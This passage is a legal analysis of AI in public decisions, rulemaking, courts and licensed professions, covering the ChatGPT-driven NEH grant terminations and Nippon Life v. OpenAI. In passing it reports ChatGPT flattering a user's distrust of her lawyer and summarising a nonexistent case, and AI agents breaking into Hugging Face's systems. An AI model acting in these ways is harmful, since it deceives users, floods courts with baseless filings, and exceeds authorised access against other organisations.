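Fox didn't define DEI and testified that he wasn't sure how ChatGPT understood it. Neither he nor Cavanaugh read the grant applications. ChatGPT answered yes for a whaling museum that wanted an "inclusive" exhibit, for an edition of the surviving laws of ancient Rome, and for a history of how the plastics industry influenced city codes. It also answered yes for a discussion series on Chinese American veterans but no for one for veterans in West Texas, explaining that the second "focuses on veterans".

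Fox copied the answers into the lists he sent to the acting chairman, Michael McDonald, who didn't know they came from ChatGPT. McDonald asked him to spare the grants whose stated rationale showed no connection with DEI, but wrote in the same email that "it's your decision". Fox and Cavanaugh rejected the request. DOGE staff wrote the termination letters, typed McDonald's name at the bottom and sent them from an account outside the agency. Only about 40 grants from the Biden years survived.

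The government defended the terminations partly by saying that McDonald had made the final decision. McMahon called McDonald's signature a "fig leaf". He couldn't explain why some grants survived and others didn't, and he conceded in his email that the choice was not his. The Free Speech Center's entry on the case still describes McDonald as having cancelled the grants on information from subordinates, which is the impression the letters gave.

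The government also argued that any discrimination in the classifications came from ChatGPT. Judge McMahon rejected this because DOGE had chosen the tool, written the prompt and set the criterion. Fox called the answers an "intermediary step", but the government couldn't point to one case in which he had disagreed with ChatGPT's explanation and kept the grant. McMahon held that once the government adopts such classifications in its official actions, they "are the Government's own for constitutional purposes". She noted that lawyers caught citing cases invented by a chatbot could have made the same excuse, but that most had accepted their punishment.

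She found that DOGE had no statutory authority over the grants. She also found that the terminations breached the First Amendment by penalising grants for their viewpoint and their association with the previous administration, and that they breached the constitutional guarantee of equal protection because ChatGPT's explanations were often based on race, religion or sex. According to Bloomberg Government's *Mass Termination of Humanities Grants Deemed Unlawful, Enjoined* (2026), the 143-page opinion permanently blocks the government from enforcing the terminations.

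The plaintiffs could prove this only because they obtained the government's files. The government first handed over 27 documents as its complete record, none of which mentioned ChatGPT. After the judge ordered it to produce the rest, it found about 3,700 more. Few people who lose a benefit will have the lawyers to obtain such files.

### What the ruling leaves undecided

The opinion does not forbid a machine to decide. Its holding on authority is that DOGE took a decision that belonged to someone else, which would have been true even if Fox had sorted the grants by hand. If McDonald had instead used ChatGPT himself to find recipients who had failed to file required reports, and had followed the statute's procedure for dealing with them, the main grounds of the ruling would not have applied, even if he had accepted every answer without reading it.

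The plaintiffs argued under the Administrative Procedure Act that the agency had acted arbitrarily by ending grants in bulk without considering them individually. Of their claims, this came closest to the question of whether a chatbot's 120-character explanation counts as an agency's reasoning when the criterion is lawful. The case leaves that question open. McMahon didn't decide the claim, because recent Supreme Court orders had left it unclear whether her court could hear such claims about grants and the plaintiffs had already won on other grounds.

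*A Judicial Wake-Up Call on Government by AI* (Ascher, 2026) takes the main lesson to be that language models are tools, and recommends that agencies use them only where accountable officials can meaningfully check the work. That is good advice, but the court didn't require it. The judge treated the absence of review as evidence that DOGE had adopted ChatGPT's answers, not as a violation in itself.

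Treating the output as the government's own usefully stops officials from blaming the machine, but it could also help an agency that wants to automate. If the machine's classification is the agency's act, the agency can argue that the body Congress named has made the decision. A statute that names an agency, rather than a chairperson or an officer, would be especially open to that argument. The ruling also comes from a single trial court, and other judges don't have to follow it.

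### Writing and cutting federal rules with AI

Federal agencies have been planning to use AI to draft regulations, which bind far more people than a grant decision. In January 2026 ProPublica reported that the Department of Transportation intended to draft rules with Google's Gemini. "We want good enough," the department's general counsel said, according to meeting notes. He told colleagues that a draft shouldn't take more than 20 minutes and that a rule could go from idea to White House review in 30 days.

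At a demonstration for more than 100 employees, the presenter said Gemini could do 80% to 90% of the work of writing rules. Gemini then produced a document that resembled a proposed rule but seemed to one attendee to lack the text that would become law. According to a staff member, the department had already used AI to draft an unpublished aviation rule. One administration technology official called the department's claim to be leading a wider federal effort "a marketing thing", and a second official also doubted it.

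The Treasury has reported a tool that can identify regulations to rescind and draft regulatory documents, according to *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026). The DOGE plan to cut half of all federal regulations, as set out in a leaked presentation that ProPublica describes, also relied on AI. It had AI draft all the submission documents and left attorneys to edit them.

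The law on rulemaking regulates the reasoning behind a rule and leaves agencies free to choose how they draft it. Agencies must consider the relevant factors, explain any model they relied on, respond to public comments and avoid fully prejudging the outcome, according to a piece in Tech Policy Press. An official can meet these requirements with a draft from Gemini. Compliance becomes doubtful when a model also reads the comments and writes the replies, because the officials with the power to change the rule may never have seen the objections. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention already uses generative AI to analyse comments, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies*, which also reports former officials' warnings that courts may overturn rules made with AI.

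Officials may formally make the decision while the procedure pushes them to accept the AI's recommendation. According to a post on the Yale Journal on Regulation's blog, the housing department and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau used SweetREX, a DOGE tool for finding rules to cut. The agencies treated its recommendations as presumptively correct, and staff who disagreed had to justify themselves in writing, while those who agreed apparently did not. This procedure seems to satisfy the constitutional doctrines, since a human could always reject a recommendation, but the extra writing would give a busy official a good reason to accept it.

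This may not have happened as described. The advocacy group Public Citizen says it is unclear whether DOGE ever used SweetREX, and that the housing department hasn't commented on whether the tool was deployed. Skerry (2026), writing for the same group, opposes any use of AI in rulemaking. Jones and Ünel, in *Do Large Language Models Dream of the Administrative Procedure Act?*, make the narrower point that greater efficiency may reduce transparency. Newhouse (2026), in *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions*, reports growing concern that agencies will find AI-assisted decisions harder to defend. The dispute over SweetREX somewhat supports these last two concerns, because outsiders can't even establish whether agencies used the tool.

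Some officials expect the human role to shrink further. A Transportation Department technology manager told a conference that many people see humans as a "choke point" and predicted that humans would end up monitoring "AI-to-AI interactions", ProPublica reported. Another post on the Yale Journal on Regulation's blog describes a hypothetical model that picks a rule's subject, decides what to do, justifies the decision and rebuts the comments. An agency head could still sign the result, and a challenger would have to show that the signature was only a formality.

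### Article 22 and the credit score

European law addresses that problem more directly. Article 22 of the GDPR restricts only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. Under guidance from European data protection authorities, human involvement counts only if it is more than a token gesture and the person has the authority and competence to change the decision. In 2023 a Dutch appeal court applied this idea to Uber and found that the staff involved in dismissing drivers for suspected fraud had played little more than a symbolic part.

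The European Court of Justice extended the rule in the SCHUFA case of December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had given a woman a score, and a lender had refused her a loan. The agency argued that it only calculated the score and that the lender made the decision. The Court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, it reasoned, people would lose the protection, because the agency would not count as making a decision and the lender couldn't explain the score.

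Under the reasoning in SCHUFA, ChatGPT's classifications of the humanities grants might have counted as the decisions, regardless of who signed the letters. SCHUFA goes further than the NEH ruling, in which McMahon attributed the machine's output to the people who adopted it. The European court was willing to treat the output itself as a decision made before any person acted.

One exception in Article 22 lets a company automate a decision that is necessary for a contract. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed widening this exception in its "digital omnibus", a package of amendments to EU digital laws. Companies could then rely on the exception even if a human could have made the decision. The package would also reword the article as a list of conditions under which automated decisions are allowed, which would weaken the argument that it gives people a right to a human decision-maker.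 Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 goes further, replacing most of the ban with a right to contest decisions.

Government agencies mostly rely on a different exception, which covers decisions that EU or national law authorises with suitable safeguards. National legislators therefore largely decide what limits apply to agencies.

### German discretion and French self-learning algorithms

Since 2017, section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act has allowed an agency to issue a fully automated decision only if a legal provision permits it and the decision involves no discretion or margin of appraisal. An official has discretion if the law leaves open what to do once its conditions are met. A margin of appraisal is the latitude courts give officials to judge whether a vague condition is met, for example when grading an examination.

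Under a rule that reserves discretionary decisions for humans, software can compute a fee from a fixed table but can't choose whether to close a restaurant. The rule applies however capable the software is, so it is more durable than one based on competence. But a legislature can get around it by replacing discretion with detailed criteria, and will be under pressure to do so if automation saves enough money.

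The German rule also doesn't cover social benefits, where one might most expect protection. A separate code governs them and permits a fully automatic decision unless there is reason for an official to handle the individual case. The agency must consider relevant facts that the claimant supplies and the automatic process would miss. A contested disability review would presumably give an official reason to step in, but a person or program would first have to identify it as contested.

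French law focuses on whether officials understand the system. In June 2018 the Constitutional Council, which reviews legislation, upheld a law that let agencies base individual decisions entirely on algorithms. The Council relied on several safeguards. The agency must tell the person that an algorithm made the decision and, on request, explain the algorithm's main rules. An official must be able to reconsider the decision without relying on the algorithm alone. The agency also may not use sensitive data such as health records, so a fully automatic decision on someone's disability seems to be prohibited.

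The Council added that the agency must understand and control the algorithm well enough to explain to the person, in detail and in an intelligible form, how it worked in their case. An algorithm that can revise its own rules without the agency's control and approval can't be the sole basis for a decision.

The ban on self-revision might not rule out language models, even though they learn their rules from data, because most stop learning before anyone uses them and an agency could test and approve a fixed version. The duty to explain in detail probably would rule them out, because nobody can yet fully explain how a large model reached a particular answer. An agency might offer the model's own written explanation instead, and a court would have to decide whether that describes how the model worked or merely sounds plausible.

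### Oversight under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, which include those used for public benefits and many used in policing and migration. Under Article 14, overseers must be able to interpret a system's output, override it and stop the system. They must also stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong. Organisations that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the training and authority to do it.

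An overseer could meet these requirements while watching thousands of decisions without stopping any. The Act does reserve sign-off for humans in a narrow set of cases, when a system identifies people remotely by their faces or other physical features. Two competent people must separately confirm an identification before anyone acts on it, although EU or national law can waive this for police and border agencies when it would be disproportionate.

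The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026. In its omnibus package, the Commission proposed postponing them because the technical standards weren't ready. For uses such as benefits and courts, the duties would apply from December 2027 at the latest.

### Judges

Almost everyone agrees that humans should make judicial decisions, yet the rules requiring this are weak. Under the AI Act, systems that help judges research the law or apply it to facts are classed as high-risk. A recital in the Act states that AI may support judges but that final decision-making "must remain a human-driven activity". Recitals are explanatory paragraphs that precede the binding articles, so they guide interpretation but do not create a ban of their own.

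French law is stricter, and since 1978 has forbidden courts to base a judgment of someone's conduct on automated processing that profiles their personality. France's code of civil procedure also allows only a natural person to serve as an arbitrator, the private judge whom parties to a dispute choose. In the United States, by contrast, the American Arbitration Association introduced an "AI arbitrator" for some construction disputes in late 2025. The system drafts the award, and a human arbitrator reviews and signs it.

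US courts have relied mostly on guidance. In July 2025 the office that administers the federal courts advised judges not to delegate core functions, such as deciding cases, to AI, and left individual courts to set their own policies. The Illinois Supreme Court's policy makes judges responsible for their decisions whatever technology they use. California requires courts that allow generative AI to adopt rules for its use, including duties to check its output.

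The closest thing to a binding rule in the United States comes from a case about an older technology. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider a computer-generated risk score at sentencing but not treat it as decisive. The judge has to explain the other factors that support the sentence. This requirement may not prevent reliance on the score, because a judge persuaded by it could probably find other factors to cite.

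Guidance does not always prevent mistakes. In 2025, two federal judges, in New Jersey and Mississippi, withdrew error-filled orders. They told the Senate that an intern in one office and a law clerk in the other had used AI, and that the drafts had gone out before the usual review. Both orders had been issued under a judge's authority before lawyers in the cases noticed the mistakes.

China has the most explicit statement of the principle and some of the heaviest use of AI in courts. In December 2022 its Supreme People's Court declared that AI may not decide cases in place of a judge, however far the technology advances. AI results may serve only as a reference, judges remain responsible, and they may stop using the system at any time. But a few months earlier the South China Morning Post had reported that judges had to consult an AI system on every case and give written reasons if they rejected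 its recommendation. If that was accurate, accepting a recommendation was easier for judges than rejecting it, as it was for the staff who reportedly worked with SweetREX. The 2022 declaration gives judges a right to ignore the system, but it doesn't settle whether their superiors will object if they do.

### Albania's AI minister

In September 2025 Albania appeared to abandon the requirement that government ministers be human. Prime Minister Edi Rama presented an AI system called Diella as the minister for public procurement. Diella had started as an assistant on the state's website for public services. Rama promised that it would make government tenders free of corruption, and a few days later it was shown addressing parliament by video as an animated woman in traditional dress.

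The legal change was much smaller. Albania's constitution requires ministers to be eligible for election to parliament, and a program isn't. The presidential decree appointing the government gave Rama responsibility for setting up and running Diella but didn't make it a member of the government. Any authority Diella has over tenders would therefore have to come from Rama or from the officials who award contracts under the procurement law.

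The humanities endowment case was nearly the reverse of Diella's. McDonald held the office but had lost control of the decisions, while ChatGPT, which had no title, supplied the reasons for ending more than a thousand grants. A law that only controls who may be called a minister, judge or chairperson would have prevented Diella's appointment but not this use of ChatGPT.

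## Unauthorized practice of law and legal AI

Every US state reserves lawyers' work for people with a licence, even though lawyers hold no public office. Anyone without a licence who does this work for another person commits the unauthorized practice of law, which is a crime in many states. This rule affects AI companies more directly than the limits on agencies and judges do, because it binds private businesses and covers the kind of help that chatbots give every day.

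### What counts as practising law

States define the practice of law differently. Stacey Marz, who administers Alaska's courts, described the rules as "a real varied continuum of scope and clarity" (Butler, 2026, *How AI-powered access to justice is impacting unauthorized practice of law regulations*). Illinois has a very broad definition that covers drafting court papers and other legal documents, managing a case, and "all advice to clients, and all action taken for them" in legal matters. The insurer Nippon Life (2026) relies on this definition in a lawsuit against OpenAI.

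Taken literally, that would cover accountants and estate agents. In practice, much depends on the difference between legal information and legal advice. Information is the same for everyone who asks. Marz described advice as applying the law to one person's circumstances and recommending what to do. A court clerk can tell a tenant how long tenants have to answer an eviction notice, but can't tell her that her landlord delivered the notice improperly and that she should ask the judge to dismiss the case.

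The distinction between legal information and legal advice worked well for print. In 1967 New York's highest court let Norman Dacey keep selling *How to Avoid Probate!*, a book of forms and instructions, because he did not deal with individual readers. A chatbot gives both information and advice in one conversation, and a user can move from one to the other just by adding a few details about their own case.

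Enforcement is mostly up to state supreme courts and the bar bodies that work under them, though prosecutors can usually act too. In one case, the Supreme Court of Ohio agreed with its board on unauthorized practice that a man who had held himself out as an attorney should face an injunction and a civil penalty. It dismissed a second charge for lack of evidence, even though he had never responded to the complaint. Competitors have a harder time bringing a case, so a violation may go unchallenged if the lawyers' own regulators do nothing. In 2023, a federal judge in Illinois dismissed a law firm's suit against DoNotPay, which had advertised a "robot lawyer", because the firm couldn't show that DoNotPay had harmed it.

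People may represent themselves in court, a right that dates from 1789 in federal courts (Shah and Levy, 2026, *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*). This exemption from unauthorized-practice rules covers only the litigant, so a friend who wrote the litigant's court papers would be breaking the law. The litigant may use a chatbot to write them, but it is unsettled whether the company that provides the chatbot is breaking the law.

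For licensed lawyers, the rule works more like a sign-off reservation. They have long been able to delegate research and drafting to unlicensed assistants, as long as they supervise the work and take responsibility for it. An AI company that sells to law firms is therefore much safer legally than one that sells the same model to the public.

### From open practice to a closed profession

For part of the 19th century, many states let almost anyone practise law. New Hampshire gave the right to every citizen over 21 in 1842, and Indiana's 1851 constitution gave it to every voter, according to Kalish (2026) in *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work*. Illinois was stricter, and in 1841 its Supreme Court refused to accept a court paper signed by a plaintiff's unlicensed agent, explaining the restriction as protection against "the mistakes, the ignorance, and unskillfulness of pretenders".

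Late in the century, lawyers began to do more of their work outside the courtroom, on deeds, trusts and contracts. Banks, title companies and collection agencies, which could do this work in bulk, began to compete for it, and state bar associations campaigned to stop them. New York barred corporations from practising law in 1909 and Illinois did so in 1917. In 1930 the American Bar Association (ABA) set up a national committee on unauthorized practice. The broad Illinois definition comes from a 1933 case against a taxpayers' association that had organised litigation for its members.

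The rule therefore protects clients from incompetence and lawyers from competition, and the two are hard to separate. A company that sells cheap legal help to millions of people looks much more like the bar's corporate rivals of the 1910s than like the unlicensed agent of 1841.

### The software cases

Courts applied the rule to software long before chatbots. In 1999 a committee of the Texas Supreme Court won a federal case against Parsons Technology, which sold a program called Quicken Family Lawyer. It contained more than 100 forms, such as wills and leases, and filled them in using the customer's answers. Parsons argued that practising law requires some personal contact with a client. The judge disagreed and banned sales of the program in Texas.

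The ban lasted only a few months. The Texas legislature changed the definition of legal practice to exclude software that clearly states it is not a substitute for a lawyer's advice, and an appeals court then set the ruling aside. Texas still has this exemption. Its drafters were thinking of form-filling programs, but the words "computer software" could easily cover a chatbot with a disclaimer.

The Reynoso case of 2007 went further, and no legislature reversed it. A man going through bankruptcy had paid $219 to use a website advertised as an expert system with knowledge of the law. The software determined where his information belonged on the official forms, selected which property he could claim to keep, and added legal citations. A federal appeals court held that this was personal legal guidance, even though a program supplied it, and that the business behind the site had practised law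 without a licence in California. The court treated the program's choices as the seller's, so it didn't have to decide whether software can be a lawyer.

LegalZoom, which sells legal documents online, fought similar disputes in several states. In 2011, a federal judge in Missouri refused to dismiss the main claims in a suit by its customers. The judge reasoned that selling a blank form is lawful, but that LegalZoom's customers answered questions and received a finished document, so the company had done the drafting. LegalZoom settled. In 2014, South Carolina's supreme court approved a settlement that found the company's business lawful there.

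In 2008, North Carolina's bar told LegalZoom to stop. After years of litigation the two sides settled, and in 2016 the state legalised interactive legal software on conditions. A North Carolina lawyer must review every template, and the provider may not disclaim liability. These terms protect customers much better than the Texas disclaimer, but they are hard to apply to a language model, which writes new text for each user and has no fixed templates for a lawyer to review.

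*Lola v. Skadden* (2015), a dispute over overtime pay, may matter more to the future of reserving legal work for lawyers than the cases about selling software. David Lola was a lawyer who reviewed documents for the law firm Skadden, through an agency, at $25 an hour. He sought overtime pay, which federal law doesn't guarantee to people who are practising law. He said he only looked for set search terms, sorted documents into set categories and sometimes blacked out text according to a protocol. An appeals court let his claim proceed because, on his account, "he provided services that a machine could have provided". At the hearing, both sides had accepted that someone doing work a machine could do entirely by itself is not practising law. The order set no precedent, and the case settled.

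If courts adopted the test that work a machine can do is not legal practice, the work reserved for lawyers would shrink each time machines improved, and no legislature would have to vote on it. In 2015 the test took document sorting out of legal practice. By 2023 OpenAI's GPT-4 had scored about 297 on a simulated bar exam, which Shah and Levy note was enough to pass in every jurisdiction. If drafting a will stops being legal practice once a model can do it, unlicensed people can draft wills too, and the rule no longer protects clients from bad human drafters.

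The court also had a narrower reason. It read North Carolina law to mean that practising law requires at least a little independent legal judgment, and Lola had described work that involved none. In 2015 the two tests led to the same result, because machines could only do the parts of legal work that needed no judgment. They now lead to different results for drafting a court motion. The judgment test is better for anyone who wants the reservation to last, because the task stays reserved however capable machines become. But an AI company can respond that its software only predicts text, exercises no judgment, and therefore can't practise law.

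### Nippon Life v. OpenAI

OpenAI has made roughly that argument in a case about a disability claim. Graciela Dela Torre had disability insurance through her employer. Nippon Life stopped paying her in November 2021, after deciding that she was no longer disabled, and she hired lawyers and sued. In January 2024 she accepted a payment and gave up all claims connected with the policy. The court dismissed her case with prejudice, so she couldn't bring it again.

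A year later she wanted to reopen it, and her lawyer told her she couldn't. According to Nippon Life, she uploaded his reply to ChatGPT, asked whether he was gaslighting her, and got the answer that he was. She fired her lawyers and carried on with ChatGPT's help. It drafted a motion to reopen the case, on the grounds that her former lawyers had pressured her into signing a blank signature page and that she had seen the terms too late. The judge denied the motion in February 2025, writing that her "second thoughts" were no reason to reopen a lawsuit.

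In that closed case she also filed 21 other motions, a subpoena and eight notices and statements. She then sued two other companies and added the insurer as a defendant. In the new case she filed 44 motions, demands and similar papers, plus 14 requests for judicial notice, which ask a court to accept a fact without proof. The insurer counts nearly 90 filings in total, all written by ChatGPT or with its help, while Kalish puts the total at over 60. One filing cited a court decision that doesn't exist, and ChatGPT summarized the decision when the insurer asked about it. In another, she demanded medical proof from the insurer's lawyer, who had been hurt in an accident, after the judge had granted him extra time.

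In March 2026 the insurer sued OpenAI in federal court in Chicago, accusing it of interfering with the settlement contract, aiding an abuse of the legal process, and practising law without a licence. The insurer wants $300,000 for its costs, $10 million in punitive damages, and an order forbidding OpenAI to practise law in Illinois. Such an order could affect every user in the state. Under the 1933 definition, even answering a question about a parking ticket might count as practising law.

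Illinois has two statutes that could apply. The Attorney Act, which dates from the 1800s, provides that "no person" may practise law without a licence. A 1917 act forbids corporations to provide legal services. Kalish thinks the 1917 act is the obvious fit, but the insurer relied only on the Attorney Act, which has let OpenAI argue about what ChatGPT is. Since nobody disputes that OpenAI is a corporation, the argument under the 1917 act would be about what it sells.

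The word "person" in the Attorney Act may not cover software. Butler quotes lawyers who disagree about how much this matters. Cathy Cunningham, a legal editor, says AI can't commit unauthorized practice because it isn't a person. Nathanael Player, who runs the Utah courts' self-help centre, answers that the company that made the AI is a legal person, though he isn't sure whether that has any consequences for ChatGPT. Player seems right about the company, and the Reynoso court treated a software business as a person.

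OpenAI asked the judge in May 2026 to dismiss the case. It said ChatGPT "neither has nor uses any degree of legal knowledge or skill", according to RTÉ's *OpenAI says ChatGPT is not a lawyer, asks to dismiss lawsuit*. The company argued that Dela Torre had a right to represent herself and to use a tool to do it, and that the judges in her cases were responsible for dealing with any bad arguments she made. OpenAI also denied that ChatGPT could have the knowledge or intent needed to interfere with a contract.

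Kalish accuses OpenAI of inconsistency for claiming that ChatGPT uses no legal skill while praising it as a helpful tool that improves access to justice. The two positions aren't strictly contradictory, since a calculator is helpful without knowing any mathematics. Still, it is hard to believe that a system uses no legal skill when it can pick the right procedural rule and draft a motion under it.

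The insurer replied that the defendant is OpenAI, and that a company is responsible for its tools. It argued that OpenAI showed the necessary intent in how it trained the model, and that it knew about Dela Torre's chats because it monitors them. It also cited academic work finding that AI agents show some of the behaviour courts treat as signs of intent, such as persisting and changing strategy without human correction. OpenAI answered that persistence isn't enough and that the AI would have to desire the outcome.

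The insurer then gave the judge OpenAI's own account of a security breach, arguing that it contradicted the claim that ChatGPT merely predicts words. OpenAI had published the account after a large group of its AI agents broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. It described the agents as "hyperfocused" on a goal and explained their actions by what they knew.

Intent matters for the interference and abuse-of-process claims but should matter much less for the licensing claim, because an unlicensed person who gives legal advice out of kindness still breaks the law. The dispute over licensing is whether ChatGPT's help amounted to legal practice, and whether OpenAI was the one practising. On the facts alleged, the help looks like practice, because ChatGPT assessed her lawyer's letter, chose legal grounds and wrote the motion. Pierga (2026), in *GPT, Esquire*, concludes that a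 human who did the same would probably have broken the rule.

Many lawyers still doubt that the insurer will win. One says in The Indiana Lawyer's *Can ChatGPT practice law?* that all the claims imply some agency on ChatGPT's part, although it produces nothing without a user's input. Eran Kahana argues in Stanford Law School's *Designed to Cross* that the case is really about a defective product and that the licensing claim raises the wrong question. Kahana prefers the other two claims because a court could accept them without deciding whether AI can practise law. It would only have to find that OpenAI's system foreseeably produced meritless filings that hurt someone else.

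That fits the facts better, because the insurer was never ChatGPT's client. The Illinois court of 1841 wanted to protect the person who receives bad legal help, and here that person was Dela Torre. She hasn't sued, and she has told a court that ChatGPT is a tool for people like her. The complaint comes from her opponent, which had to pay lawyers to answer the filings.

In October 2025 OpenAI changed its terms to forbid using ChatGPT for "tailored advice that requires a license" unless a licensed professional is suitably involved. OpenAI said that the model's behaviour hadn't changed, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice*. A lawyer interviewed by The Indiana Lawyer thought the new terms could help the insurer by suggesting that OpenAI had known of a problem. Kahana regards such terms as a disclaimer that shifts blame to users.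 Since 1999, Texas has required legal software only to carry a disclaimer.

The case was still pending in October 2026. If OpenAI wins because ChatGPT isn't a person, the rule will restrict only human competitors, and Dela Torre's neighbour could be punished for giving advice that a chatbot is allowed to give to anyone in Illinois. Some reformers want states to limit the rule explicitly to human conduct. Butler describes this proposal alongside others that would permit approved legal AI tools or let companies test them under supervision.

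### Lawyers who use AI agents

Licensed lawyers may use AI for much of their work, but they remain responsible for the result. In 2024, the American Bar Association told them to understand the tools, keep clients' information confidential and review what the AI produces. That advice suits a chatbot that drafts text for a lawyer to review, but an AI agent may send an email before anyone reviews it. Bar associations have started to write rules for such cases.

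The Florida Bar has gone furthest in naming tasks that AI agents should not perform. A proposed advisory opinion, reported by Robert (2026) in *Florida Bar takes aim at agentic AI in new proposed guidelines*, states that agents should never take depositions (the questioning of witnesses under oath before trial), negotiate claims or do anything else that calls for a lawyer's own judgment. Under the proposal, lawyers should tell clients when they are communicating with an AI program and when an agent is recording a conversation. Lawyers should also warn clients that any chats clients have with an outside AI service may not be privileged, so an opponent might be able to obtain them.

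The opinion also shows how a harmless task can grow. If a lawyer gives an agent broad access and asks it to manage the calendar, the agent could have other agents read the lawyer's email, record meetings and write to attendees. A bar committee is due to vote on the proposal in the second week of December 2026, and a final vote would probably follow in the spring.

A ban on AI taking depositions should be fairly easy to enforce, because the witness and the other side's lawyer would notice if no human asked the questions. The more general ban on AI doing work that needs a lawyer's judgment has the same weakness as the judgment test in *Lola*. If an AI agent drafts a settlement letter and the lawyer sends it unchanged after ten seconds, nobody outside the office can tell whose judgment went into it.

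California's Senate Bill 574, signed by Governor Newsom, forbids lawyers to delegate the practice of law to generative AI from 1 January 2027 but lets them use it for assistance, according to *California bill explicitly regulates attorneys' generative AI use* (Carolino, 2026). The law firm Holland & Knight reads this as allowing AI to help with research, drafting, correspondence and reviewing evidence, while the lawyer stays responsible for the legal analysis. On that reading, the ban changes little for a lawyer who already checks the AI's work.

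The law's rule on citations is more demanding. Courts keep catching lawyers who cite cases that a chatbot invented, and California lawyers will have to personally verify every citation they file, whether it came from AI, a colleague or an old brief. The law thus reserves the performance of one small task for humans, while otherwise leaving the drafting open to AI. The rule is easy to enforce because a judge can check whether a cited case exists.

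California treats arbitrators more strictly than lawyers and forbids arbitrators to delegate any part of their decision-making to generative AI. The American Arbitration Association probably could not use its AI arbitrator there, because that system drafts the award.

The New York State Bar Association's *Legal Ethics Guidelines for Lawyers’ Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), approved on 31 October, cover agents under the title "Agentic AI and Systems Authorized to Act", directly after the supervision of nonlawyers, vendors and automated systems. That order makes sense because lawyers are already responsible for what their assistants do. The association is a voluntary body and its guidelines aren't binding, but they could influence what disciplinary committees expect of a careful lawyer.

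### Whether the rule has kept AI out of legal work

People without lawyers now file large numbers of AI-written complaints. Shah and Levy ran a detector on 1,600 federal civil complaints, 200 from each year since 2019. It flagged one of the 800 complaints from the years before ChatGPT, 1% of those from 2023 and 18% of those from early 2026. With so few false alarms in the earlier complaints, detector error is unlikely to explain the rise.

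The number of self-represented litigants has grown at the same time. For nearly two decades they accounted for about 11% of federal civil cases, excluding prisoner cases, but their share reached 16.8% in fiscal year 2025. The annual count rose from an average of about 23,200 to 41,490. Nearly all the growth comes from plaintiffs rather than defendants. It is concentrated in areas such as civil rights and consumer credit, where writing the complaint is a large part of the work, and hardly appears in patent or securities cases.

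Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* objects that detection software is unreliable and that the study overlooks other causes of self-representation, such as the economy. The economy is a weak explanation, because the share of self-represented cases barely changed during the recession that began in 2007. Shah and Levy don't claim to have proved that AI caused the increase, and proving it would be difficult because everyone in the country gained access to the same chatbots at about the same time.

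A second study reached a similar result with a different method. Cohen-Sasson (2026), in *The New Pro Se*, scored complaints on how uniform their sentence lengths were, how varied their vocabulary was, and how often they used words common in AI writing. Some complaints scored highly even before ChatGPT's release, so he subtracted that earlier rate. On this measure, AI accounts for 13.9% of free-form complaints written since the release, but only 4.3% of those written on court forms. Both studies probably miss people who used a chatbot for research and then wrote the complaint themselves.

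Most of the plaintiffs don't seem to be habitual litigants. In about 79% of the complaints that Cohen-Sasson flagged, the plaintiff hadn't appeared before in his sample, compared with 70% of the others. The flagged complaints contained more legal citations, but courts dismissed them more often (61.1% of finished cases, compared with 53.6% for the rest). Plaintiffs won 6.4% of the flagged cases that ended in a judgment and 8.4% of the others, but there were too few of these cases for the difference to be meaningful.

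These results give some support to the old worry about incompetent help, but bad help from AI may not have caused the extra dismissals. AI may have encouraged people with weak claims to sue, and they might have done no better without it. According to eDiscovery Today's *Spike in Pro Se Filings* (2026), the overall dismissal rate for self-represented litigants rose only from about 60% to 63% after AI became widely available. Cohen-Sasson also points out that if more people sue and the share who win stays the same, more people win.

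Self-represented litigants' use of AI adds to courts' workload. By mid-2025, self-represented cases were generating 158% more docket entries per court in their first six months than before AI, partly because there were more cases and partly because each one involved more activity. Each entry is a motion, response or order that may need a judge's attention. The unauthorized-practice rule does not limit these filings, because the litigants are exempt. Judges have instead imposed fines, including one of $10,000 on a Missouri litigant whose appeal relied on invented cases.

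Lawyers haven't obviously lost work to this. Shah and Levy find that the number of cases with lawyers was roughly flat before and after the change. Cohen-Sasson finds a fall of about 3% but doesn't clearly attribute it to AI. Many of the new litigants may never have been able to afford a lawyer.

The rule against unauthorized practice of law has deterred companies that openly sell legal help. Butler reports that Colin Rule, who runs the online dispute resolution company ODR.com, left one state's market as soon as its bar sent him a letter about unauthorized practice. In January 2023, DoNotPay dropped a plan to feed arguments through an earpiece to a defendant in traffic court, after its founder said state bars had threatened him with prosecution. General-purpose chatbots kept answering legal questions. The rule has therefore been hardest on companies that specialize in law, although regulators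 could inspect and test their products more easily than a chatbot that answers questions on any subject.

Some courts now provide their own chatbots. Alaska's court system developed one with a legal technology company to help people without lawyers, and the federal court for northern New York has one that guides them through its procedures, according to Pierga.

Courtrooms are still mostly closed to AI. In March 2025 a man representing himself before a New York appeals court played a video in which an AI-generated figure began to argue his case. The judges stopped it almost at once and scolded him for not telling them what it was, though he could have read the same words aloud.

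## Licensing laws in medicine and therapy

States reserve medicine and therapy for licence holders much as they reserve legal work for lawyers. But in these fields, legislatures have begun to write new rules about AI instead of leaving courts to extend the old ones. By November 2026, seven states had laws that the trade press describes as bans on AI therapy, and several had barred health insurers from letting software refuse care on medical grounds.

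### Control of the title and control of the practice

Under professional licensure, the state forbids people to practise an occupation without a licence. The state can restrict the title, so that only a licence holder may use the word "psychologist" or put certain letters after their name. It can also restrict the practice, so that only a licence holder may diagnose or treat people, whatever they call themselves. An unlicensed person who advertises as a "life coach" obeys the title rule but breaks the practice rule if they provide psychotherapy.

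CalMatters' *As AI 'therapists' dish out advice* (2026) describes a chatbot character named "Psychologist" that presents itself as an expert in "empathy" and "active listening". Its maker could probably satisfy a law that restricts only professional titles by renaming it "Listener" and adding a disclaimer that it isn't a clinician, without changing its conversations. The disclaimer shouldn't help under a law that restricts the practice of therapy, because that law applies to the conversations themselves.

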